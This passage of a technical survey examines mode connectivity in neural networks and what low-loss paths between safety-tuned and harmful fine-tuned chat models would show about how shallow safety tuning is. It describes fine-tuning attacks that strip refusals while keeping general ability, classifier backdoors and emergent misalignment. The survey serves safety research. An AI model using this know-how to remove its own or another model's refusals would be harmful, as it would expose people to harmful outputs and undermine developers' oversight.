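For very wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, the barrier fell to zero. It stayed above zero for networks of ordinary width, and on ImageNet it fell by 67%. These results don't refute the conjecture, because the algorithm tries only a tiny fraction of the possible orderings. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed a pair of solutions that no reordering can connect, but those solutions didn't come from ordinary training.

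Part of the barrier that remains after matching is a side effect of averaging. Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022), in *REPAIR*, found that matched neurons in two networks typically have a correlation of only about 0.4. If each signal has variance $v$, their average has variance

$$\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac12\times0.4\right)v=0.7v.$$

The signal thus loses 30% of its variance in the first layer and keeps weakening with depth, until the last layers barely respond to the input. Restoring each signal to its usual strength cut the barrier by 74% for ResNet-50 on ImageNet and by 90% for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, although the corrected network no longer lies exactly on the line. So two networks can have a high barrier between them even if they solve the task in compatible ways.

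A fine-tuned model inherits its neuron order from its parent, so re-ordering should matter much less for safe and harmful versions of one chat model. Juneja and colleagues ran the matching algorithm on their BERT classifiers, and it left every neuron in place. Neuron order therefore probably doesn't explain the barrier between their clusters, although the algorithm may have missed a better ordering.

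### Shape or box

If neuron order doesn't explain a barrier, the two models may use different features of the input. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, using networks whose features they could control.

They define a mechanism through what a model ignores. Take a dataset $D$, and let $D_{i\leftarrow a}$ be the same data with feature $i$ (the background, say) set to the value $a$. A model is invariant to feature $i$ if changing the feature at random leaves its loss the same:

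$$L(\theta;D)=\mathbb{E}_a\,L(\theta;D_{i\leftarrow a}).$$

Two models are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same features. Whether they count as similar depends on which features the researcher tests, so two models that pass may still differ in other ways.

Lubana and colleagues added a 3-by-3-pixel box to CIFAR-10 images, in a position that depended on the class. A network could classify the picture by the object or by the box, and the box is much easier to learn. They trained some networks with the box on a chosen share of the images and others with no boxes. To see what each network had learned, they removed the box, moved it to a random position, or kept it and swapped the picture behind it for one from another class.

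Both kinds of network have low loss on images with correctly placed boxes. One kind uses the box, while the other ignores it and recognises the object. The curve-finding method of Garipov and colleagues joined the two with a simple curve along which accuracy stayed high. The straight line between them had a barrier, even after the neurons were re-ordered.

The curve didn't preserve either mechanism. Networks at different points on it did equally well on the data used to find the curve, but they responded differently when the box moved or the picture changed. So a curved low-loss path can lead from one mechanism to another, and the theorem of Şimşek and colleagues implies that such a path always exists if the networks have enough spare neurons.

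Lubana and colleagues then conjectured that if two solutions have a barrier on the straight line under every re-ordering, they must use different mechanisms.

### Fine-tuning that leaves the box in use

Lubana and colleagues also took networks trained on images with boxes and fine-tuned them on images without boxes. This should make the networks rely less on the box. The outcome depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update.

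With a small or medium learning rate, loss on boxed images stayed flat along the straight line between the original and fine-tuned networks, and the fine-tuned network still used the box whenever one was present. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the network stopped depending on the box. But if every original training image had a box, even a small learning rate produced a barrier and a new mechanism. Such a network had learned nothing about the objects themselves, so it had no existing alternative to using the box.

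A second experiment used only 2,500 clean images for fine-tuning. The table gives test accuracy (in %) for ResNet-18 when 60% of the original training images had boxes. In the last column, an answer counts as correct if it is the one the box indicates, so a score near 10% means the box doesn't affect the network's answers.

| Fine-tuning method | No box | Correct box | Random box | Correct box, other picture |
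|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, learning rate 0.01 | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| Plain, learning rate 0.001 | 75.8 | 98.7 | 17.5 | 90.1 |
| New final layer only | 71.6 | 95.1 | 36.3 | 57.1 |
| Connectivity-based | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.75 |

Plain fine-tuning looks successful when the model is tested only on clean images, but a misplaced box lowers accuracy to around 20%. A large learning rate removed the dependence on the box, but it also erased most of what the model had learned in its original training and gave poor accuracy on clean images.

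The last row is the remedy of Lubana and colleagues, which deliberately builds a barrier. It minimises

$$L_{\text{clean}}(\theta)+\mathbb{E}_t\big|1-L_{\text{box}}(\gamma(t))\big|+\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\|\bar r_k^{\text{box}}-\bar r_k^{\text{clean}}\big\|^2.$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean images. The second pushes the loss on boxed images towards 1 at $\gamma(t)$, a random point on the line back to the original network, usually near the middle. Without a target, this loss could grow indefinitely. The third reduces the difference between the network's average internal responses to each of the $K$ classes with and without boxes.

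The barrier's importance varied across tests with one term removed. On CIFAR-10, the method still scored 69.3% with random boxes without the barrier term, so most of that score came from matching the internal responses. On a similar version of CIFAR-100, removing the barrier term lowered the random-box score from 36.4% to 17.5%.

Keeping the barrier term but dropping the third term sometimes led the network to avoid the answer that the cue indicated. In a dataset that paired each CIFAR-10 image with a picture of clothing as the cue, accuracy was 74.2% without the cue but only 40.4% with a correct one. This is a different mechanism, as the barrier term requires, but clearly not the desired one.

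### Does a flat line mean the same mechanism?

Under the conjecture, a barrier on the straight path between two models is a sign that they use different mechanisms. People who call safety tuning shallow would need the converse, that a straight path without a barrier is a sign of the same mechanism. An earlier workshop abstract from the project, *Mechanistic Lens on Mode Connectivity*, made this stronger claim. The 2023 paper makes only the first claim, and its conclusion allows that models with different mechanisms may be linearly connected.

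There is some support for the converse, that models with different mechanisms have a barrier between them. In the fine-tuning experiments, flat lines and unchanged mechanisms generally occurred together. Lubana and colleagues also proved, for a simplified network with one hidden layer, that if two solutions rely on features of different complexity, no re-ordering makes them linearly connected. They present this as confirmation of their conjecture, but it supports the converse. The result also doesn't cover features of equal complexity.

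A very small model shows what can happen in that case. Suppose that a picture's shape and its box each give the right answer as a number, $x_1=x_2=y$, and that the model predicts $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. The weights $(1,0)$ use only the shape and $(0,1)$ only the box. Every mixture of the two predicts

$$(1-\alpha)x_1+\alpha x_2=y,$$

so the loss is zero along the whole line. Now let the box vary independently of the shape, with both equal to $+1$ or $-1$ at random. If the shape still gives the right answer, the average squared error is $2\alpha^2$, which rises from 0 at one end to 2 at the other. The two ends have entirely different mechanisms, and the original data can't reveal it.

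Very wide deep networks can behave in a related way, even though they are not linear. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, independently trained networks 16 to 32 times the usual width became linearly connected without re-ordering their neurons. The weights of each network act on largely separate directions, so the averaged network carries both sets of signals and gives nearly the same answers as a vote between the two. This explanation does not require the two networks to use the same features.

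Safety tuning resembles the plain fine-tuning that Lubana and colleagues studied, which often left the old mechanism in use. If the loss stays flat along the straight line from a pre-trained model to its safety-tuned version, that would fit the claim that the tuning left harmful capabilities in place, but it wouldn't establish it. In the image networks, a test with the box put back exposed the surviving mechanism. The equivalent for a chat model is to look for conditions under which the old behaviour returns.

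The safety-tuned model and a harmful one clearly respond differently to harmful requests. If the loss on ordinary text stays low along the straight line between their weights, as their shared history suggests, then the line joins two models with different mechanisms for handling such requests, so it can't be evidence that they share one. A barrier would be more informative, and might mean that the attack had damaged general abilities as well as removing refusals.

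### What the highest point leaves out

Barrier height also describes a whole line by its worst point, which is usually near the middle. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) looked at the stretches near the ends. They trained 100 ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10 at 16 times the usual width, paired them, and matched the neurons in each pair. A tenth of the way from one network to the other, test accuracy was on average 0.18 percentage points higher than at the nearer end, but it then fell towards the midpoint.

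The gain is small, but it depends on the direction of the step. Without matching, the same step lowered accuracy by 0.07 points, and a step towards a random point at the same distance made almost no difference. In networks with 95% of their weights removed, the gain was about 1.5 points.

Kiss and colleagues found little sign that the mixed network had picked up the far network's knowledge. Out of 10,000 test images, the mixed network gave the nearer network's answer on about 9,880, and most of its remaining answers were the nearer network's second choice. About 60 answers changed from wrong to right. The far network gave the same answer on 41 of these, but an unrelated third network did so on 39. A small step towards another model can therefore change behaviour without copying that model's particular answers.

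A barrier measure does not capture this rise. If the baseline is the average loss of the two ends, the barrier can never be negative, because the highest loss on the line is at least as high as the loss at the worse end. Ainsworth and colleagues point to a line on which some mixtures were better than both ends, yet the barrier was still positive.

The size of a barrier also depends on whether it is measured in loss or accuracy. In the very wide networks of *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, averaging two networks' weights halves the signal at each layer, which shrinks the output scores without changing which one is highest. Accuracy therefore stays close to that of the original networks while the loss rises. Multiplying the scores by a suitable constant reduces the loss barrier to less than 0.1 for CIFAR-10.

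For a safety-tuned model, the part of the line nearest the safe model matters most, because a few updates move the weights only a short distance. Refusals could disappear there even if the loss on ordinary text stays flat all the way to the harmful model. Testing this requires measuring the attack success rate at many points along the line.

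## Do the findings carry over to large language models?

Most of the networks in these experiments were small and classified images. The 2018 experiments with curves included one language network, trained on the Penn Treebank, and the BERT models only classified pairs of sentences. Chat models are transformers with billions of weights that generate text.

### Models with and without a common start

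In an early study, *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models*, Qin, Qian and colleagues (2022) looked for low-loss paths between the different solutions that fine-tuning reaches from one pre-trained model. They also examined how the training settings, tuning method and data affect the connection. They compared only two solutions at a time and didn't strictly define a good connection, so their work doesn't show how far a connected region extends.

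Model merging, which combines the weights of several models into one, relies on low-loss paths between those models. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) calls starting from the same pre-trained model the most important condition for such paths. Models fine-tuned from the same starting point have similar weights, which limits how far the loss can rise between them.

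Safe and harmful versions of one chat model are therefore easier to connect by a low-loss path than separately trained transformers. Attempts to connect separately trained transformers gave poor results until 2025, because researchers corrected for only some of the ways the weights of equivalent models can differ.

### Symmetries beyond neuron order

A transformer keeps a vector of numbers for each word, called the residual stream, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from other words, and a feed-forward block made of ordinary neurons. Both take the stream as input and add their results back to it.

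The neurons in a feed-forward block can go in any order, as in other networks, and so can the heads in a layer. But a head also has internal freedom. It uses two matrices, $W_V$ and $W_O$, to decide what to copy from other words, and only their product affects the output. For any invertible matrix $M$,

$$(W_V M)(M^{-1}W_O)=W_V W_O.$$

Suppose an attention head's two matrices are single numbers, 2 and 3. A head with −2 and −3 computes the same thing, because both products are 6. Averaging the two heads' weights gives 0 and 0, so the averaged head outputs zero. Re-ordering neurons or heads can't fix this, because the weights differ in sign. Two models that compute the same function can therefore have a high loss barrier between them even after a perfect re-ordering.

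The residual stream has a similar freedom. If we rotate the whole stream, and adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the outputs stay the same. This works because the normalisation step between layers rescales the vector to a standard length whatever its direction. (Many models use a slightly different normalisation, but an exact rewriting of the weights brings them into this form.)

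Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, sorted these symmetries into four classes: re-orderings, re-orderings that may also split a unit into parts, rotations and reflections, and arbitrary invertible changes. They then trained two small six-layer GPT-2-style models from scratch on a collection of books. To align the models, they mixed their weights in roughly equal parts, measured the mixture's loss on training text, and adjusted the re-orderings and the rotation of one model to lower that loss. These adjustments did not change that model's own outputs.

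Averaging the models as trained gave a barrier of 4.35, which multiplies perplexity by about 77. Aligning them with re-orderings alone lowered the barrier to 1.58. Allowing the rotation as well lowered it to 0.41, which still multiplies perplexity by 1.5. So most of the barrier between the two language models came from how their weights stored what they had learned. For small vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the barrier fell to zero.

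Many current chat models have less of this freedom. They use rotary position encoding, which marks the place of each word by rotating some of a head's internal signals. How strongly word $m$ attends to word $n$ then depends on

$$x_m W_Q\,R_{m-n}\,W_K^{\top}x_n^{\top},$$

where $x_m$ and $x_n$ are the two words' vectors, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the matrices that choose where the head looks, and $R_{m-n}$ is a rotation set by the distance between the words. Without the rotation, any invertible $M$ applied to $W_Q$ could be cancelled by a matching change to $W_K$. With $R$ in between, the change cancels only if it rotates and scales each pair of dimensions separately. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, proved that, apart from unusual settings of the weights, no other symmetries remain on this side of the head. For a head with 128 dimensions, the number of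 free choices drops from 16,384 to 128.

### Up to seven billion weights

Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, extended the alignment to much larger models. They added the symmetries inside the attention heads and transformed both models instead of holding one fixed. Transforming both makes good alignments easier to find, although they proved that it allows no new ones, since a single transformation can always replace the two.

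They used pairs of published models. For each size of Pythia, one model was trained on a collection of text and the other on the same collection with duplicates removed. The two 1.8-billion-weight models were trained on different collections. The table gives barriers on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, measured from the average loss of the two models in each pair.

| Pair of models | Barrier before alignment | Barrier after alignment | Perplexity at the ends | Highest perplexity after alignment |
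|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 6.28 | 0.18 | 71.3, 64.7 | 82.5 |
| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | 0.23 | 17.7, 17.6 | 22.3 |
| Hugging Face 1.8B | 7.50 | 0.55 | 15.7, 15.0 | 26.7 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3.74 | 0.18 | 13.2, 13.0 | 15.7 |
| OLMo-7B | 8.10 | 1.53 | 10.8, 11.6 | 51.8 |

Large models can evidently be joined by a nearly flat line, but not all are. The two 7-billion-weight OLMo models have a large barrier between them, and Li and Shen suggest that training data, starting weights and the course of training matter as well as size.

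The low barriers should be treated with caution. A tenth of the way along the line between the Pythia-6.9B models, perplexity dips to 9.7, well below the 13 at the ends. The alignment was learned from WikiText, which is also the source of the test text, so it probably tuned the mixtures to Wikipedia articles. It can't improve the ends, because it leaves their outputs unchanged. The loss rises by 0.48 from the dip to the peak, compared with 0.18 from the ends.

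Tran and colleagues reached a more negative result. When they re-initialised and retrained only the first attention layer of a model, they reliably found flat straight lines between the retrained models. When they re-initialised whole models, they found flat lines only on small datasets, and not on WikiText-103 or two other large text collections. However, they aligned the models by comparing weights, without measuring the loss of any mixture. In Li and Shen's experiments, that kind of alignment barely helped on language models, and for Pythia-1B it raised the barrier slightly, from 4.60 to 4.75. A better search might therefore find flat lines that Tran and colleagues missed. They point out that it is very hard to show that no flat line exists, because nobody can certify that a given alignment is the best one.

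### Bends and optimisers

Letting the path bend removes most of the remaining barrier, at least in small models. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 models with 30 to 50 million weights on five text collections. They aligned pairs of models by the method of Theus and colleagues, then added a single trainable bend to the path, as Garipov and colleagues had done in 2018. The average barriers ranged from 0.18 to 0.45 on the straight paths and from 0.01 to 0.06 on the bent ones. This is the closest match to the 2018 result in a transformer that predicts text, although the models are more than a hundred times smaller than Llama-2-7b-Chat.

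Zhang and colleagues mainly studied the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. AdamW is the standard choice, and Muon is newer. If training with AdamW converges, no single weight in the solution exceeds a certain size. Muon instead limits how much each weight matrix can stretch its input. For networks with one hidden layer, they proved that under each limit, all the perfect solutions form one connected set if the network is wide enough. They also constructed a dataset for a network with only two hidden neurons where the two optimisers' solutions lie in separate regions, and any path between the regions reaches a squared-error loss of at least one half.

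The GPT-2 models had no such obstacle. Along a path from an AdamW model to a Muon model, the loss stayed between 3.48 and 3.55, while the stable rank of a layer rose steadily from 61 to 140. Stable rank measures how evenly a layer spreads its effect over many directions. The structure of a language model's weights can therefore change a great deal while its loss on text barely changes.

### Rare behaviour in an average

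For a safety-tuned model, the question is whether refusals can disappear unnoticed along such a path. Simple arithmetic shows that they can. Suppose that a share $f$ of a dataset tests refusal and the rest is ordinary text. The average loss is

$$L=f\,L_{\text{refusal}}+(1-f)\,L_{\text{ordinary}}.$$

Suppose one in every 10,000 words a model predicts is the first word of a refusal. If the model's probability for that word falls from 90% to 0.7%, the loss on it rises from about 0.1 to about 5, and the model almost never refuses. The average loss over all the words rises by only 0.0005, far less than any barrier in the table. The loss on WikiText, which contains no requests that a model should refuse, might not rise at all.

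*Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* reasonably assumes that a path with low loss on a whole dataset also has low loss on its training and test portions. Since losses can't be negative, the loss on a fraction $f$ of the data is at most $L/f$, where $L$ is the loss on the whole dataset. The assumption therefore works for large portions, but a tiny portion can have high loss even when $L$ is low.

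A mixed model can also lose ability even when the barrier is low. The barrier for Li and Shen's Pythia-1B pair was only 0.23, but the mixed model scored well below the original on three multiple-choice tests. Accuracy fell from 83.9% to 64.4% on science questions, from 71.0% to 56.4% on everyday physical reasoning, where guessing scores 50%, and from 56.7% to 37.2% on easy school science. A model in the middle of a low-loss path may therefore be considerably less competent than the models at its ends, although Li and Shen note that they used a limited amount of text for the alignment and that more might preserve these abilities better.

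A behaviour can also switch abruptly while an average changes smoothly. Yang, Si and colleagues (2026), in *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation*, mixed two versions of Alibaba's chat model Qwen3-4B. The Instruct version answers directly, and the Thinking version first writes out a long chain of reasoning. They tested the mixtures on five sets of maths problems and counted the answers that contained the marker for written reasoning.

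| Share of the Thinking model | Average accuracy (%) | Answers with marked reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.4 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 81.0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 85.3 | 64 |
| 0.7 | 89.9 | 100 |
| 1 | 88.2 | 100 |

Accuracy rises fairly evenly up to a share of 0.7, but almost all of the change in behaviour happens between 0.3 and 0.7. The behaviour also changes at different points for different problems. At an even mix, 83% of the answers to grade-school problems contained marked reasoning, compared with 50% for problems from a hard 2024 competition. If refusal behaves in the same way, the model would start answering some harmful requests much earlier on the path than others, and a single average would not show this either.

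The comparison with refusal is only an analogy, because Yang and colleagues did not test harmful requests. They also inferred that the two models are linearly connected from the cosine similarity of their weights, which exceeds 0.99 in every layer, rather than measuring a loss barrier in this experiment. This similarity is weak evidence, because two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.99 still differ by 14% of their length.

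### Text that the model writes itself

Next-word loss measures how well a model predicts text that somebody else has written. After each guess, the test supplies the correct word, so one bad guess doesn't affect the next. In a conversation, the model continues from its own words, so an early choice can change everything that follows.

A small rise in loss can be enough to turn a refusal into compliance. For example, a model that always picks the most probable word might have two candidates for the first word of its answer, one that begins a refusal and one that begins a compliant answer. If the probability of the refusal word falls from 51% to 49% and the other's rises from 49% to 51%, the loss on the refusal word rises by only 0.04, but the model begins to comply. This matters more if safety tuning mainly affects the first few words of a response, as some researchers argue.

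The best measured example comes from image generation. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* reports low-loss paths between two diffusion models trained on photographs of flowers. Diffusion models generate pictures by removing noise step by step. The method moves one model a small step towards the other, restores the usual spread of its weights, trains it briefly until the loss is low again, and repeats. It moves only a few layers at first and gradually adds the rest. The procedure took 59 hours on one graphics processor.

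Training loss on this path never exceeded 0.03, compared with a peak of 0.17 for AutoNEB, the method of Draxler and colleagues. On held-out images, the peaks were much closer, at 0.15 and 0.18. The researchers then had 41 models along the path each generate 1,000 pictures from the same random noise. Although these models had practically the same training loss, those in the middle of the path generally produced worse pictures than those at the ends, by a standard measure of how closely generated images resemble real ones.

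A diffusion model trains by removing noise from real photographs, but it generates a picture by repeatedly denoising its own output. Similarly, a language model trains on existing text but generates an answer by continuing its own output. So a language model with low next-word loss can probably still give poor or altered answers, though the size of the effect in chat models could be quite different.

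### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning there is no fixed text to predict. If $R(u,y)$ is the reward for answering a prompt $u$ with a response $y$, training tries to raise the expected reward,

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid u)}\,[R(u,y)].$$

We can still treat $-J$ as a loss and look for paths along which it stays low. But next-word loss is computed on the same text for every model on the path, whereas reward is computed on each model's own answers, so the text being scored changes along the path.

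A flat reward along a path is also weaker evidence of unchanged behaviour than a flat loss. Suppose a reward model gives 0.8 to both a polite refusal and a careful, partial answer. A path could then lead from a model that always refuses to one that always answers, with the same expected reward at every point. A very low next-word loss on a set of refusals would rule this out, because it requires the model to give the words in those refusals a high probability.

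This difference matters for safety because OpenAI used reinforcement learning to remove the refusals of gpt-oss. But the experiments on transformers described here don't show how much it affects connectivity. Theus and colleagues, Li and Shen, Zhang and colleagues, and Tran and colleagues all measured losses on fixed data. The maths tests of Yang and colleagues are closer to reinforcement learning, because a correct final answer could serve as a reward and the model can reach it in its own way. But unlike a maths problem, which has one right answer, a borderline request may have several acceptable ones.

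### Agents that take many steps

Many models now work as agents that use tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and decide what to do next based on the results. Small differences between two models can add up over a long task. If an agent has a 99% chance of completing each step correctly, and one failure ruins the task, it finishes a 100-step task 37% of the time. At 98% per step, it finishes 13% of the time.

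The same calculation applies to harmful actions. An agent with a 0.1% chance of taking a harmful action at each step has a 10% chance of taking at least one in 100 steps. If the chance per step rises to 1%, the chance over 100 steps rises to 63%. A change from 0.1% to 1% per step would be easy to miss in a test with a few hundred single questions, and it would hardly affect the average loss on text.

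These figures assume that every step is independent, which is often wrong. An agent may notice a mistake and correct it, or refuse at the start and never reach the later steps. None of the transformer experiments described here ran agents at points along a path, so they don't show whether the differences add up, cancel out or hardly matter. To measure this, researchers would need to give the same long tasks to several models along one path and count completed harmful tasks as well as refusals.

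## What would a path between a safe and a harmful model prove?

What a path would prove depends on which loss is low along it. Safety tuning and harmful fine-tuning train a model to give opposite answers to the same requests, so neither loss can stay low along the whole path from the safe model to the harmful one.

### Two objectives and a shared loss

Group a model's possible answers to a harmful request into refusals and compliant answers. Let $S$ be the negative logarithm of the total probability of refusing, and $H$ the negative logarithm of the total probability of complying. The two probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so

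$$e^{-S}+e^{-H}\le 1.$$

A safe model with $S=0.1$ refuses about 90% of the time, which leaves at most about 10% for compliance and makes $H$ at least 2.35. At the harmful end, $H$ is low and $S$ is high, so no path can keep $S$ low throughout. A path also can't go from low $S$ to low $H$ without passing through a point where both are high. Since $S$ starts below $H$ and ends above it, the two must be equal somewhere, and at that point both are at least $\ln 2$, or 0.69.

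Only a shared loss $C$, such as the loss on ordinary text, can stay low along the whole path between a safe and a harmful model, and refusals can disappear without raising $C$ much.

The closest precedent comes from image classifiers. In *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020) connected an ordinary classifier to one trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to its images. They used Garipov and colleagues' curve-finding method to minimise the loss on unaltered images along a curve between the two. That loss had no barrier on the curve, but the loss on altered images did.

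Models along a path can even lack a behaviour that the models at both ends have. Zhao and colleagues trained two classifiers with the same backdoor, a small pattern in the corner of an image that makes the network give the attacker's chosen answer. The backdoor worked at least 98% of the time in both. They then trained a curve between the two on 2,500 clean images. A tenth of the way along it, the backdoor worked 1.1% of the time, while accuracy on clean images was 88%, about the same as at the ends. When random noise was added to the weights instead, clean accuracy fell below 25% and the backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time.

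Training the curve on clean images did nothing to preserve the backdoor. Similarly, if a curve between two safe chat models were trained on data with no harmful requests, the models in the middle of the curve could stop refusing such requests. In that case, losing refusals along a curve from a safe model to a harmful one would tell us little about the harmful model.

If the models at both ends of a path satisfy the same two conditions, a researcher can require every model along the path to satisfy them too. Cheng and Amiri (2026) did this in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* for models made to forget part of their training. A safe model and a harmful model share no condition on refusal that a researcher could require of the whole path.

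### The attack is already a path

Harmful fine-tuning moves the weights from the safe model to the harmful one in a series of small steps. Joining each set of weights to the next with a straight segment gives a continuous path. If the model stays competent throughout, this path already has low shared loss, and a curve-finding algorithm would only find another one like it.

This is the main objection to treating such a path as a discovery, and there is evidence that some attacks fit the description. Qi and colleagues reported that their harmful models still performed well on harmless tasks, and slightly better on a few, but that result covers only the end of the fine-tuning run. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested models along the direction of an attack. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B for ten steps on AdvBench, a collection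 of harmful requests, then moved the original weights varying distances towards the fine-tuned ones. Refusals collapsed quickly, while scores for general knowledge, maths and coding stayed intact.

Chen and colleagues measured benchmark scores instead of next-word loss. They also used AdvBench for both the attack's training data and the safety test, which may have made safety appear to collapse faster than it would on other requests. Still, the straight path between the safe and harmful models already seems to meet most of the requirements that a curved path would have to meet.

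Theory also makes a path unsurprising. Lubana and colleagues pointed out that large enough networks have low-loss paths even between solutions that use different mechanisms. A safe and a harmful model may not both be exact solutions for ordinary text, but we should still expect a path between them whether safety is shallow or deep. Suppose a search would find a path 99% of the time if safety were shallow and 95% if it were deep. If we started from even odds, finding a path would raise the probability of shallow safety to only 51%. Failing to find one would favour deep safety by five to one, if we could trust the search.

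The objection doesn't cover every case. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned all of Llama's weights, the model lost general knowledge as well as refusals, so that run probably didn't follow a low-loss path. Finding a low-loss path from the safe model to an equally compliant but more competent one would show that the damage to general knowledge was avoidable. A path would also be a new finding if the harmful model didn't come from an attack, for instance if a developer had tuned the same pre-trained model to be helpful without teaching it to refuse.

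### Safe and harmful points on a ring

Defenders of the hypothesis could reply that a path has measurable properties even if its existence is no surprise. It has a length and a highest point, and refusals fail somewhere along it. A model with only two weights, $x$ and $y$, shows what these numbers can reveal. Let the shared loss be

$$C(x,y)=(x^2+y^2-1)^2,$$

which is zero on a circle of radius 1 and positive everywhere else. Put the safe model at $(1,0)$ and the harmful one at $(-1,0)$. The straight line between them runs through the centre, where the loss is 1. A chain with one bend at $(0,1.2)$ peaks at the bend, where the loss is $(1.44-1)^2$, or about 0.19. The semicircle has no loss anywhere.

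Suppose refusals fail when $x$ drops below some threshold. The last four columns of the table give the distance travelled from the safe model before that happens.

| Route | Total length | Highest shared loss | Threshold 0.99 | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0 | Threshold −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| One-bend chain | 3.12 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 1.56 | 2.81 |
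| Semicircle | 3.14 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.64 | 1.57 | 2.50 |

With a threshold of 0.8, safety is gone after 0.64 of the semicircle's 3.14 units, about a fifth of the way, while with a threshold of −0.8 it lasts for 2.50 units, about four fifths. The semicircle has the same ends, length and loss in both cases, so a researcher who measured only the shared loss couldn't tell a model with shallow safety from one with deep safety.

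Measuring where refusals fail helps, but the result depends on the route. For the threshold of 0.8, the three routes give distances of 0.20, 0.31 and 0.64. The shortest ends at a damaged model with a shared loss of 0.13. If we allow a shared loss of at most $\varepsilon$, the nearest point on the threshold is at a distance of

$$d=\sqrt{0.4-\sqrt{\varepsilon}}$$

for any $\varepsilon$ up to 0.13. That gives 0.63 when we allow no loss at all and 0.55 when we allow 0.01. A distance to failure therefore means little unless it comes with a limit on lost ability.

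The ring also shows that training need not follow a low-loss path even when one exists. Suppose the attacker minimises $(x+1)^2$, which is lowest at the harmful end and does not account for ordinary text. Gradient descent from the safe model then runs straight through the centre of the ring, over the peak in the shared loss, instead of following the semicircle.

### What length, height and failure point can tell

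The length of a curve is a poor measure of how deep safety is. Garipov and colleagues found different curves between the same two networks, so the length of any one curve is only an upper limit on the length of the shortest. Length also depends on when the attacker stops. Another thousand steps of harmful training may move the weights much further without changing the safe model or the point where its refusals first failed.

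Comparing path lengths across models is even harder, because the symmetries of attention heads let us rescale the weights, which changes the distances without changing any output. Distances are easier to interpret when we compare two behaviours within the same model.

Barrier height also depends on the attacker's choices. The straight line from a safe model to its harmful copy joins the start of a training run to its end. Vlaar and Frankle (2021), in *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, studied such lines, mostly for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Pre-training on ImageNet removed barriers and improved test accuracy. Using less training data also removed or lowered barriers, but it reduced accuracy. Changing the weight decay affected both the shape of the loss along the line and the accuracy, but the two were not correlated.

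Vlaar and Frankle also found that the distance between a network's initial and final weights didn't reliably predict a barrier. Most of their networks started from random weights, so the details may differ for fine-tuning. But their results suggest that two attacks on the same chat model could produce barriers of different heights just because the attackers chose different settings.

The point where refusals fail is more promising, since it describes the behaviour we care about. Some evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model misbehave much more broadly. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models mastered the narrow task before the misbehaviour appeared. In most cases, stopping early avoided the misbehaviour and kept more than 90% of task performance. Comparing only the first and last models would have missed this. However,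 emergent misalignment was consistent in only 2 of the 12 open models tested, and it is not the same as losing refusals.

Changing the path that training takes may not help if misbehaviour comes with learning the task itself. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules on one narrow fine-tuning task, hoping to reach other solutions. They found no strong run that was better aligned overall at a similar or lower training loss, though better solutions may exist that their search missed.

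A path may also have more than one failure point. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) reports the effects of copying weight matrices from safety-tuned models into versions without safety tuning. Copying the feed-forward layers restored at least 2.7 times as much refusal as copying the attention layers, but adding more safety-tuned blocks sometimes made the model refuse less. If refusal depends on combinations of layers, it could fail, return and fail again along a single path. Researchers should therefore record every crossing of the threshold, not just the first.

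### A test that could discriminate

No one seems to have published an experiment that trains a curve between a safety-tuned chat model and a harmful-tuned one. The closest is in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024), which follows the straight line from the pre-trained Llama-2 7B to its chat version. At points along the line, it measures how clearly the model's internal activity separates safe requests from unsafe ones. The line itself is not trained, and its harmful end is a model that has not yet learned to refuse rather than one tuned to be harmful.

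A fuller test would begin with a pre-trained model that the researchers safety-tune themselves, so that they can later repeat exactly the same procedure with another behaviour. They would then fine-tune the safe model $\theta_S$ into several harmful models, using different data, seeds and learning rates, and keep only those whose loss of ability stays within a stated limit. Another harmful model should be tuned directly from the pre-trained weights to answer both harmless and harmful requests helpfully, so that no attack has already produced a path to it from $\theta_S$.

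For each harmful model $\theta_H$, the researchers could train the kind of curve used in *SAM-on-the-Curve* (2026), a cubic Bezier curve with two bends, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$:

$$\phi(t)=(1-t)^3\theta_S+3t(1-t)^2\beta_1+3t^2(1-t)\beta_2+t^3\theta_H.$$

A quadratic curve has only one bend, so changing it changes both halves of the path. A second bend allows the part near the safe model, which matters most here, to be shaped separately.

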